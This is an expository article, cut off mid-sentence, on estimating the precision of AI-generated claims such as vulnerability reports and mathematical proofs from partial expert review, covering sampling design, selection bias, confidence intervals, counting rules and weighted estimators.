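# Estimating the Precision of AI-Generated Claims from Partial Expert Review

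## The problem and the statistical ideas it needs

AI systems can now write proofs, flag software flaws and extract facts from documents faster than experts can check the results. Estimates of how often the output is correct are therefore usually based on the part that someone has reviewed. For example, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) reports on a public dashboard that its Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate software vulnerabilities by November 2, 2026, and that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. The problem is to estimate how many of the other 31,590 are real.

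Anthropic describes human review as the rate-limiting step in its program. Digital libraries have the same problem when AI systems write summaries and collection descriptions. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, point out that the amount of generated text can grow much more easily than the staff's capacity to check it. Partial checking is an old practice. Factories inspect a few items from each lot, and pollsters interview a small fraction of the electorate. Survey statistics apply here with little change. For example, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, treat the material on which an AI system is evaluated as a finite population with a fixed but unknown average, which a sample can estimate.

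### Claims, batches and precision

A claim, the unit being counted, is one statement by an AI system that someone can judge correct or incorrect. In the vulnerability program, a claim is a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. A batch is the complete, fixed list of claims that an estimate covers, and the reviewed subset is the part that experts have checked.

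Precision is the share of claims in the batch that are correct under a stated standard. If K of the N claims are correct, precision is p = K/N. This number is fixed, even if unknown, because each claim is either correct or incorrect before any expert reviews it.

Precision is easy to confuse with recall, the share of the true things out there that the system found. One set of counts shows the difference. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that reads chatbot answers to questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and flags the answers that assert something unsupported. Among 288 answers the scorer raised 138 flags. A reference rater agreed with 120 of them and identified 4 unsupported assertions that the scorer had missed. Treating each flag as a claim, precision was 120/138, or 87%, and recall was 120/124, or 97%. (The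 reference rater was itself a language model, so the percentages measure agreement between two AI systems.)

Computing recall requires knowing about the 4 missed cases, which checking the 138 flags could not reveal. Similarly, reviewing every one of Anthropic's candidates would not show how many flaws the models missed. A study can also measure recall without measuring precision. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) did this by planting errors in scientific papers and counting how many the AI reviewers caught. When a reviewer criticized a passage that nobody had altered, the comment could have been a false alarm or could have identified a genuine mistake in the original paper. Measuring precision would have required expert annotation. Statisticians normally use "true positive rate" to mean recall, but Anthropic's dashboard uses it for the share of reviewed findings that the firms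 confirmed, which is precision within the reviewed subset.

A model's success rate also differs from its precision, because it is measured over all the tasks the model received, not just those it attempted. Suppose a model attempts 50 of 200 mathematical problems and gets 45 right. Its precision is 45/50, or 90%, and its success rate is 45/200, or 22.5%. A model that skips hard problems can therefore have high precision while solving very few of the problems it received.

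### Why the reviewed share can differ from precision

A review gives the share of reviewed claims that the experts accepted. This can differ from the share of the whole batch that is correct because the selection of claims for review may favor correct or incorrect ones, because the experts may misjudge some claims, and because of chance.

How experts choose which claims to review affects the estimate whenever that choice is related to correctness. Experts will tend to overestimate the share of correct claims if they begin with those that look easiest to confirm, and to underestimate it if they begin with the suspicious ones. A method is biased if its results, averaged over all the samples it might have produced, differ from the true value. When the cause is a link between being reviewed and being correct, the error is called selection bias. Crayton's scorer shows how large the effect can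 be. Its precision was 87% on a set of 288 answers that gave equal weight to each model and type of prompt, but 68% on a set of 550 that Crayton had deliberately filled with difficult cases.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI "scribes" (software that drafts clinical notes for doctors), used language models to find errors in the notes and had clinicians judge samples of the findings. In one sample, the clinicians upheld 20 of 21 findings. But the study also cites work by a software vendor in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Both sets of verdicts can't be right, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether the clinicians missed most of the errors or the automated reviewer raised many false alarms. Anthropic also acknowledges that a security firm may have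 wrongly accepted or rejected a vulnerability.

Even with a fair draw and perfect reviewers, chance affects the estimate, because a different draw would have given the reviewers different claims. The effect is large in *One note in three*, which has only 21 findings and reports its estimate of 95% as compatible with anything from 77% to 99%.

Of these gaps, only the one due to chance is certain to shrink as experts review more claims. Reviewers who accept one bad claim in five will probably still do so after ten thousand claims. Selection bias disappears if the experts check the entire batch, but otherwise checking more claims chosen in the same skewed way can leave it almost unchanged.

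Even very large surveys can give inaccurate estimates. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, examined self-reported voting intentions before the 2016 US presidential election. The data suggested a tiny correlation, about −0.005, between supporting Donald Trump and having an answer in the survey. Meng calculated that with a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people would give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India in 2021, a survey with a typical sample of 25,000 overstated COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 37 percentage points on average, compared with 14 points for a survey of 2,700.

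### A random sample of 100 claims from 1,000

Random selection makes a claim's chance of being reviewed independent of whether the claim is correct. Suppose a computer draws 100 claims for review from a batch of 1,000, with every possible group of 100 equally likely to be drawn. This is simple random sampling. Each claim's chance of selection, called its inclusion probability, is 100/1,000, or 10%. If the experts make no errors and find 90 of the sampled claims correct, the natural estimate of the batch's precision is 90%.

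The estimation method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true value over all possible samples, though any single estimate can still be well off. Suppose a much smaller batch has five claims, four of them correct, and an expert reviews two. There are ten possible pairs. Six contain two correct claims and give an estimate of 100%, and the other four contain the incorrect claim and give 50%. The average over the ten pairs is exactly 80%, the true value, although no single pair gives that estimate.

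The standard error measures how far off it is likely to be. It is the standard deviation of the estimate over all the samples that chance could have produced. For a proportion, the university lecture *Simple Random Sampling* (2025) gives the variance, which is the square of the standard error, so that

SE = √[ (N − n)/(N − 1) × p(1 − p)/n ]

where N is the size of the batch, n the number of claims reviewed and p the precision. Since p is unknown, the observed 90% takes its place:

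SE = √[ 900/999 × (0.9 × 0.1)/100 ] ≈ 0.028, or about 2.8 percentage points.

A common variant divides by n − 1 and gives 2.9 points, which makes no practical difference here. The factor (N − n)/(N − 1) is the finite-population correction. It accounts for the part of the batch the experts have already checked, and it falls to zero once they have checked everything.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. When the sample is reasonably large, the estimates from repeated draws roughly follow a bell curve, and about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The approximate 95% interval here is 90% ± 1.96 × 2.8 points, or from 84% to 96%. When the sample is small or the precision is close to 100%, the bell curve fits badly and exact methods are safer.

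The size of the batch has little effect on the standard error here. If the 100 claims had come from a batch of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the standard error would have been 3.0 points instead of 2.8. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough however big the pot, provided the cook has stirred it well. A larger sample does improve precision. With 400 of the 1,000 claims reviewed and 90% of them correct, the standard error drops to about 1.2 points and the interval runs from 88% to 92%.

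Batch size matters much more when the goal is to learn whether a batch contains any errors, which is the problem that Bańka and Chudziak analyze. In one of their examples, a document contains 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a reviewer checks 5 at random. By their formula, the reviewer misses both false claims about 76% of the time. With 80 claims and the same 2 errors, the figure is 88%. The added true claims raise the document's precision from 95% to 97.5%, but they also make a clean check weaker evidence that the document has no errors. A reviewer who finds no errors has learned something about precision, but may have learned very little about whether a few serious mistakes remain.

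All of this depends on the claims being drawn at random. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 claims are correct, and that a correct claim is twice as likely to be selected for review as an incorrect one, perhaps because it is quicker to read. A review of 100 claims will then find about 95 correct on average, and the formula will give an interval of roughly 91% to 99%. A review of 400 will find about 379 correct, with an interval of 93% to 96%. Both intervals miss the true figure of 90%, because reviewing more claims narrows the interval without removing the bias in how they were selected.

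Kawano and colleagues ran much the same experiment on real data. They used a collection of chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true average satisfaction was known. They then drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, and analyzed them as though every response had been equally likely to be drawn. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

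### What "95%" means

The 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval. If many teams each drew a random 100 claims from the same batch and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the batch's true precision. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in 1934 with this repeated sampling in mind.

The true precision is fixed, so a particular 95% confidence interval, such as 84% to 96%, either contains it or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists as a common misreading the claim that the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside such an interval. Attaching a probability to this one interval requires a further assumption about which values of precision were plausible before the review, and the result is a Bayesian credible interval rather than a confidence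 interval. Greenland and colleagues also calculate that, under ideal conditions, a second study of the same accuracy has about an 83% chance, not 95%, of producing an estimate inside the first study's interval. The confidence level is also different from the precision, though both are percentages and often similar ones, so a 95% interval does not mean that 95% of the claims are correct.

These mistakes are common among people with training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a confidence interval, all false according to the study's designers. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticized the questionnaire,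 but later studies using different questions also found widespread misreading.

The most consequential misreading of a precision estimate is probably to treat its confidence interval as a measure of total uncertainty. Greenland and colleagues stress that the stated coverage holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, including random selection. Treating the 6,376 reviewed findings as a random sample of Anthropic's 37,966 gives an interval of 93.7% to 94.8%, or about half a percentage point of chance error either way. But Anthropic's process prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so the interval doesn't measure the main uncertainty, which is how closely the other 31,590 findings resemble those the firms reviewed.

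## Deciding what is counted and what counts as correct

Calculating p = K/N requires deciding which claims belong to the batch, what counts as one claim, and what makes a claim correct. Different decisions about the same AI output can change its precision by far more than the 2.8 points of chance error in a random sample of 100. A large release of AI-written mathematics illustrates this.

### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

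On October 6, 2026, the AI developer OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts written by an internal model in an online repository. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each group, or family, corresponds to an open problem that OpenAI claimed to have solved fully or partly.

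According to DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), OpenAI said that 162 of the manuscripts, or about 22%, had machine-checked proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The rest had only proofs in ordinary prose.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). DeMillo and Lipton also mention that some manuscripts were revised soon after the release, but they don't say how many.

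### Problems, families and manuscripts

The sign error was a single mistake that affected 3 of the 722 manuscripts in the release, or 0.42%. It affected 1 of the 372 families (0.27%) if the three manuscripts belong to the same family, or 3 of 372 (0.81%) if they belong to three different families. None of these figures estimates the precision of the release, because mathematicians had only begun to read the other 719 manuscripts.

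Counting by problem gives a very different number. The 372 families make up 9.3% of the roughly 4,000 problems the model received. This is a success rate rather than a precision. It is a high estimate because it includes partial solutions and assumes that every family is correct.

The choice of unit can change the precision even when nobody disputes any verdict. Suppose every family contained two manuscripts, close to the actual average of 1.9, and each manuscript independently had a 90% chance of being correct. Precision by manuscript would be about 90%. Precision by family would be about 81% if both manuscripts had to be correct for the family to count as correct, and about 99% if one were enough.

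Manuscripts in the same family are often all correct or all wrong. If nine families each contain one correct manuscript and a tenth contains eleven that depend on the same false lemma, precision is 90% by family and 45% by manuscript. A reader deciding whether to rely on a particular paper needs the manuscript figure, while someone asking how many problems the model settled needs the family figure. This dependence between manuscripts also makes an estimate less certain than one based on the same number of independent claims.

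Smaller units are possible too. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) found 38 theorem statements in the twelve files that state what those proofs establish (*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*). An estimate for "the August release" could therefore use 10 results, 12 files or 38 theorem statements as its denominator.

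If a manuscript proves only a special case of a famous conjecture, it is correct to claim that the theorem holds but not that the problem is solved. Reviewers may therefore agree on all of the mathematics and still disagree about whether to count the manuscript as correct, because they are judging different claims.

The batch also needs a date, because its contents change. It had 722 manuscripts on October 6 and 719 a day later. Suppose that 20 of the original 722 were wrong and that OpenAI withdrew each one when someone found the mistake. The precision of the original release would stay at 702/722, or 97.2%, while the precision of the current repository would rise to 100% once all 20 were gone, even though the model had proved nothing new. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) avoids this problem by tying its assessment of the August results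 to a dated manuscript and a specific version of the repository.

The same reasoning applies to claims removed before publication. If a developer discards the weakest proofs, precision will be higher among the published proofs than among all the proofs the model produced. Both quantities are legitimate, but only precision among all the proofs describes the model on its own.

### What a Lean proof settles

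Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. Anyone counting correct claims can treat a result that passes this check as proved. An expert does not need to recheck the derivation and can concentrate on whether the statement Lean accepted is the one mathematicians care about.

Kallel and El Louadi separate three properties that people often conflate when they say that someone has "verified" a proof. The first is that the conclusion follows, which the kernel checks. The second is that the formal statement means the same as the informal question, which they call representational fidelity. The third is significance, meaning whether the result is new and whether it matters.

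A formal statement can differ subtly from the intended one. In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, the formal version bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. The constant c could differ from one packing to another, whereas the intended statement required one constant for all packings. The two versions differ in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", and the kernel cannot detect which order was intended. Other mismatches arise when a formal statement uses a home-made definition instead of the standard one, or restricts the theorem to a narrower class of objects.

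Checking for such problems takes little reading but a lot of expertise. In the August release, the Lean proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. One disputed statement was only 223 lines long, but the statements contained 218 definitions written for the release, and a reader has to compare each with its usual meaning. The repository labeled the whole development "agent-reviewed", which Kallel and El Louadi take to mean that no human specialist had checked that the statements were faithful.

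They also argue that no machine could do this job completely. To compare a formal statement with an informal question mechanically, someone must first write the question in formal language. That translation could also be wrong, so a person must eventually judge whether some formal text means what was intended. This seems right, but one human judgment can serve many claims. *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, has a model translate a theorem into Lean and then tests mechanically whether the result is equivalent to a reference version. People have to make sure the reference is correct, but then they don't need to read every attempt.

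During the construction of *FormalTCS*, experts revised 31% of the formal theorem statements but only 15% of the formal proofs. These are rates of correction to drafts, so they are weak evidence of how many faults remain in finished work. They do suggest that reviewers of Lean-checked claims should spend most of their time on the statements.

A formal statement may also depend on assumptions that a summary leaves out. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of 100 conjectures, needed mathematics that Lean's main library, Mathlib, could not yet express. It supplied the missing facts as named hypotheses, so some of its Lean files prove only that the conjecture holds if those facts do. The study treats these conditions as part of the claim. A reviewer who leaves them out is judging a claim that nobody has proved in Lean.

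One result from August shows how the wording of a claim determines what evidence bears on it. Connes's rigidity conjecture is, roughly, that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. OpenAI's model produced a counterexample, and a critique disputing it appeared within a day. In late August, Kallel and El Louadi still described the dispute as unresolved. By September, Sienicki and Sienicki had reported that a mathematician named Zhou had independently constructed a counterexample, with help from AI. Zhou's counterexample is a single pair of groups, so it independently supports the claim that the conjecture is false, but OpenAI's formal theorem that there is an infinite family of counterexamples rests on OpenAI's own proof.

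Sienicki and Sienicki separate such cases by distinguishing the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement the developer advertises. A batch could consist of any of these. Precision might be close to 100% for the Lean propositions and noticeably lower for the advertised achievements.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

DeMillo and Lipton deny that machine checking could settle whether a claim has entered mathematical knowledge. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes reliable through a social process in which people read, criticize, simplify and use it. They apply that argument to AI in their response to the October release.

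DeMillo and Lipton expect AI-written definitions to contain gaps, and they give the example of Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat sides. Euler had in mind solids without holes, but lacked the concepts to say so. V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with an internal cavity. Mathematicians took about a century to find a definition that excluded such cases. DeMillo and Lipton think experts will have to spend days examining AI-written definitions before they can even consider the proofs. Such gaps are another instance of the fidelity problem and a strong reason to review statements.

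They also question the checker itself, because trusting a Lean proof means trusting the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. They cite a series of bugs that let invalid proofs pass, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. An independent checker also missed the errors. These failures are a reason to fix the software and rerun the proofs, which takes little effort, but they aren't evidence against any particular result in the October release. A prose proof checked by a tired referee is hardly safer than one checked by Lean.

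They argue that a proof is valuable because other people can learn its ideas and use them elsewhere, and that if nobody can read it, people learn only whether it was verified. This is their deepest objection, and it applies even if the definitions are right and the software is perfect. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, provides some evidence that AI-written proofs are harder to follow than they need to be. In a comparison of 96 projects from OpenAI's library with Mathlib, 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, against 13% of Mathlib's. However, Sienicki and Sienicki describe two papers in which mathematicians used the construction behind one of the August results to produce new examples, so at least some of this work is readable enough to build on.

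Precision uses only one bit per claim, whether it is correct, and DeMillo and Lipton think that bit is inadequate. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a precision of 95% as a measure of how much mathematics has advanced, but it doesn't make the 95% wrong. A standard based on their view could count a claim as correct only once mathematicians have absorbed it. Precision would then be zero on the day of release and would rise as people read the manuscripts, even if the manuscripts stayed the same. That would be useful to track, but it would mostly measure the readers' progress.

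### Correct, new and important

A claim can be correct without being new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven others. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloging Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a published solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, and Weil deleted the post.

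Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke later described the work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They explain that, in practice, an "open" label on the site means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 listed problems had that label. Finding solutions that a professional had missed is useful, but the precision of the ten outputs depends on the claim being reviewed. It was 100% if the claim was "a published paper solves this problem" and 0% if it was "GPT-5 solved this open problem".

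*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, an early 2026 Google DeepMind study by Tony Feng and colleagues, describes this distinction more carefully. An AI system worked through 700 conjectures listed as open on Bloom's site and screened the results, and human experts evaluated what remained. The study addressed 13 of the problems. Five had solutions that appeared to be new, and eight already had solutions in the literature. All 13 count as correct if a solution only has to be valid, but only 5 (38%) do if it must also be new.

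*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating 13/700, or 1.9%, as the system's success rate, because the 13 combine new proofs with results found in the literature, and the 700 include problems that were open only according to the website. The ratio is not a precision either. The 13 are the candidates that remained after expert review, and computing the precision of all the candidates that reached the experts would also require the number they rejected.

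Novelty is also harder to establish than correctness, because it depends on finding no earlier version of the result. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which another AI system then translated into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of them, problem 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof was still valid, but the result could no longer be claimed as new. A label of "new" should therefore be read as "no earlier version found" and recorded with who searched and when.

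Some results fall between new and known. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in the August release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Sienicki and Sienicki made a similar point about another of the ten results, a lower bound for computing a quantity called the permanent. They thought the proof very likely correct, but wanted the text to distinguish a new theorem from the established methods behind it.

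A claim's importance is separate from its correctness, just as a software vulnerability can be real without being severe. Erdős problem 728 was open when GPT-5.2 Pro solved it, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes it as minor and within reach of known methods. Experts can disagree about importance without either being wrong, so it's better to report it as a rating beside the precision than to require it for a claim to count as correct.

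### One review with several answers

Suppose experts review 100 claims and agree on all the following findings:

- 70 are correct and new as stated.
- 12 are new, and correct after a minor repair.
- 8 are correct as stated but already known.
- 6 are wrong.
- 4 are undecidable, meaning that the experts could not reach a verdict. (Logicians use the word differently, for statements that a set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove.)

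The strictest rule counts only the first group as correct, which gives a precision of 70% among the reviewed claims. Accepting minor repairs raises it to 82%, and accepting known results as well raises it to 90%. Counting everything the experts did not find wrong gives 94%.

Repairs, novelty and undecidable claims are really three separate decisions, and combining them produces more possibilities:

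| What counts as correct | Undecidable claims count as wrong | Undecidable claims left out | Undecidable claims count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, and correct as stated | 70% | 73% | 74% |
| Correct as stated, new or known | 78% | 81% | 82% |
| New, with minor repairs allowed | 82% | 85% | 86% |
| New or known, with minor repairs allowed | 90% | 94% | 94% |

Different rules for counting and judging claims can produce the same precision. A precision of 82% could mean that the experts allowed repairs but required novelty, or that they refused repairs, accepted known results and counted undecidable claims as correct. A precision of 94% could mean 90 correct claims out of 96 or 94 out of 100.

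"Minor repair" needs a definition because a small correction on the page can fix a serious mistake. OpenAI, for example, withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. A workable test is whether someone can fix the argument without changing the claim. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly define an expository omission as a missing or compressed derivation that a reader can recover without changing the claim. If the repair adds a hypothesis or weakens the conclusion, the result is a different theorem, and the original claim was wrong.

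### Undecidable claims

Experts may fail to reach a verdict because they ran out of time, because the argument skips too many steps, or because the claim is ambiguous. In the first two cases, the claim is still either correct or incorrect, and only the review is incomplete. An ambiguous claim may be neither correct nor incorrect until someone chooses an interpretation. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) handles this by giving its labelers three options when they compare a formal statement with its source: faithful, unfaithful and not decidable. A labeler who chooses "not decidable" must mark the ambiguous phrase, so another expert can settle the question later.

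Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar category for one of the August results, a bound on the volume of certain convex shapes. Neither of its two reviewers found an error in the written proof, but one asked for minor revisions and the other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as "verification incomplete" and don't average the two opinions, since a middling score would hide that nobody had shown the argument to be wrong. Lean's check settles the claim if it is the formal theorem, but a claim that the written proof is complete remains undecided. All ten August results pass if the rule is "no confirmed error". If experts must have independently verified every step of the written proof, this one fails, as do others whose reviewers accepted parts of the argument without rederiving them.

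Leaving out undecidable claims rewards obscure writing. In the 100-claim example, leaving out the 4 undecidable claims gives 90/96, or 93.8%. Suppose the AI system had written two of its six wrong claims so confusingly that the experts could not decide those either. The figure would rise to 90/94, or 95.7%, although the system's output would be worse. Counting undecidable claims as wrong removes this incentive, but it also penalizes correct claims that are merely difficult. A careful report can give both ends of the range, which in the original example are 90% if all four undecidable claims are wrong and 94% if all four are correct.

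### Why the rule has to come before the review

The rules in the table give estimates that span 24 percentage points, while the 95% confidence interval for a random sample of 100 claims from a batch of 1,000 was about 11 points wide. Choosing the rule after seeing the results can therefore change the headline figure more than chance is likely to, even though the arithmetic is correct under every rule. This can happen without dishonesty, because a developer who sees four undecidable claims that look promising can easily come to believe that excluding them is fair, and a critic can just as easily find reasons to count them as wrong.

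Experts also need the rule to label claims consistently. If they decide halfway through that known results don't count, they may have labeled the early claims without searching the literature and the later ones after searching it. If "minor" has no definition, one reviewer will say a claim needs a minor repair when another would mark it wrong, and this difference between reviewers will look like a difference between the claims they read.

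The written rule should specify the version of the batch, the unit being counted, and whether the claim is the formal statement, the theorem in the text or the advertised achievement. It should also define a minor repair, set the date and extent of the literature search, and limit how long experts may spend on a claim before recording it as undecidable. A cutoff date for verdicts also helps, because opinions change. In an earlier exercise called First Proof, OpenAI initially considered one attempt likely correct but reassessed it after experts criticized it.

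Experts can still record correctness, repairs and novelty in separate columns, so that readers who prefer another standard can compute their own figure. The rule chosen in advance determines the headline figure.

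## Choosing which claims the experts check

After writing its counting rule, a team has to decide which claims the experts will read. A probability sample selects claims at random, giving each one a known, nonzero chance of being included. Kawano and colleagues recommend such samples for AI evaluation because labels alone can't show how a hand-picked subset differs from the rest. They also cite work on choosing small, informative sets of benchmark questions. None of the methods in that work consistently beat a random subset when the model being tested was more accurate than the models used to choose the questions.

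A probability sample can give claims different chances of being selected. Experts can concentrate on doubtful claims, or read several claims from one document, and still get an unbiased estimate if the calculation accounts for how the claims were sampled.

### Freezing the list and drawing at random

The team first numbers every claim in the batch and records anything about each one that will guide the sampling, such as the AI system's stated confidence, the type of claim and the document it came from. The team then freezes the list. A claim missing from the list cannot be selected, and no later calculation can correct for its omission.

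For a simple random sample, a computer shuffles the list and the experts review the first n claims. The shuffle starts from a number called a seed, and anyone with the list and the seed can repeat the shuffle. It's best to take the seed from a source outside the team's control, such as a lottery result published after the freeze, because a developer who can try many seeds can pick one whose sample makes the precision look higher than it is.

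Experts also need to review every claim they draw. If they skip a tedious proof and take the next claim instead, the sample will contain too many claims that are easy to judge. If they can't judge a claim, it stays in the sample, marked as undecidable.

Suppose a batch has 10,000 claims and the experts have time for 300. The AI system marked 7,000 claims as high confidence, 2,000 as medium and 1,000 as low. A simple random sample would contain 30 low-confidence claims on average, but it could contain 20 or 40. If low-confidence claims are more often wrong, the precision estimate will tend to be too low when the sample has 40 of them and too high when it has 20.

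### Sampling within strata

Stratified sampling removes this source of error by fixing how many claims the experts check from each group. The groups, or strata, must not overlap, and the team must define them before the review. In this example, the strata are the three confidence levels. Suppose the experts check 100 random claims from each and find 97 correct in the high-confidence stratum, 80 in the medium one and 50 in the low one.

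The raw share of correct claims is 227/300, or 75.7%. This is a poor estimate for the batch, because low-confidence claims make up a third of the reviewed subset but only a tenth of the batch. The stratified estimator restores the proportions. If stratum h contains N<sub>h</sub> of the N claims, and p̂<sub>h</sub> is the share correct among those reviewed in it, the estimate is

p̂ = Σ W<sub>h</sub> p̂<sub>h</sub>, where W<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>h</sub>/N.

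In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 88.9%. The experts' verdicts are the same as before, but the estimate is 13 percentage points higher.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance of this estimator as

Var(p̂) = Σ W<sub>h</sub>² (1 − n<sub>h</sub>/N<sub>h</sub>) S<sub>h</sub>²/n<sub>h</sub>,

where n<sub>h</sub> is the number of claims reviewed in the stratum and S<sub>h</sub>² is the variance of correctness within it, roughly p<sub>h</sub>(1 − p<sub>h</sub>). The factor in brackets is the finite-population correction, applied to each stratum separately. Using the observed shares, the calculation is:

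| Stratum | W<sub>h</sub>² | 1 − n<sub>h</sub>/N<sub>h</sub> | S<sub>h</sub>²/n<sub>h</sub> | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.49 | 0.986 | 0.000291 | 0.000141 |
| Medium confidence | 0.04 | 0.950 | 0.001600 | 0.000061 |
| Low confidence | 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.002500 | 0.000023 |

The contributions to the variance add up to about 0.000224. The square root of this is the standard error, 1.5 percentage points, which gives an approximate 95% interval from 86% to 92%. The high-confidence stratum accounts for more than 60% of the variance even though nearly all its claims are correct, because any error in estimating its precision affects 70% of the batch.

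### Weighting by the chance of selection

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator gives the same answer by a route that also works for designs without strata. It weights each reviewed claim by one over its inclusion probability. If y<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and π<sub>i</sub> is the claim's inclusion probability, then

p̂ = (1/N) Σ y<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>i</sub>,

with the sum running over the reviewed claims.

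A high-confidence claim in the example has an inclusion probability of 100/7,000, so its weight is 70. Medium-confidence claims have a weight of 20 and low-confidence claims a weight of 10. The estimated number of correct claims is 97 × 70 + 80 × 20 + 50 × 10 = 8,890, which is again 88.9% of the batch. In *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, Strief and Meeden explain that a weight is usually interpreted as the number of units in the population that the sampled unit represents, so each reviewed high-confidence claim represents itself and 69 unreviewed ones.

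Weighting prevents bias when experts check doubtful claims more often. A correct claim is selected with probability π, and it adds 1/π to the total if selected and 0 otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore π × 1/π = 1, whatever the value of π. An incorrect claim always adds 0. Averaged over all possible samples, the total therefore equals the number of correct claims in the batch.

Suppose the experts review 300 low-confidence claims instead of 100 and find 150 correct. The raw share falls to 327/500, or 65.4%, although the batch hasn't changed. Each reviewed low-confidence claim now has a weight of 3.33 instead of 10, so the stratum still contributes 500 correct claims and the estimate is still 88.9%. The extra reviews reduce the standard error slightly, to 1.4 points.

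*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) includes a short proof that the estimate is unbiased for any division into strata and any allocation fixed in advance, provided that experts draw claims at random within each stratum and review at least one from each. A poor division therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but it leaves the standard error larger than it could have been.

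The guarantee depends on knowing the inclusion probabilities. An expert who picks claims by instinct may also check more of the doubtful ones, but nobody would know what weights correct for that. If the team leaves out the low-confidence stratum because its claims look likely to be wrong, the other two strata support an estimate for only 9,000 of the 10,000 claims.

### Giving each claim its own probability

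Teams that have a numerical score for every claim can vary the chance of selection claim by claim. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has used every day for more than a year to estimate the share of viewed content that violates its policies. Violations are rare, so a uniform sample would contain too few for a stable daily estimate. Pinterest therefore makes an item more likely to be sampled if it has many views and a high risk score from its safety models.

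The risk score only affects which items get a closer look (by a language model, in this case) and never serves as a label. Weighting then removes the score's effect on the average, so less accurate scores usually widen the confidence interval rather than bias the estimate. Pinterest also adds a small constant to every score so that every item has some chance of selection.

Making that constant smaller increases the weights of claims with low doubt scores. Suppose each of the 10,000 claims has a doubt score between 0 and 1, averaging 0.11, and the team sets inclusion probabilities in proportion to the score plus 0.05, scaled to give about 300 reviews. A claim with a score of 0.75 then has a 15% chance of review and a weight of about 7, while a claim with a score of zero has a 0.9% chance and a weight of 107. If the constant were 0.001, a claim with a score of zero would have a weight of 3,700,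 so one such claim in the sample would represent 37% of the batch.

The variance formula explains the danger. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the variance of the estimated total as

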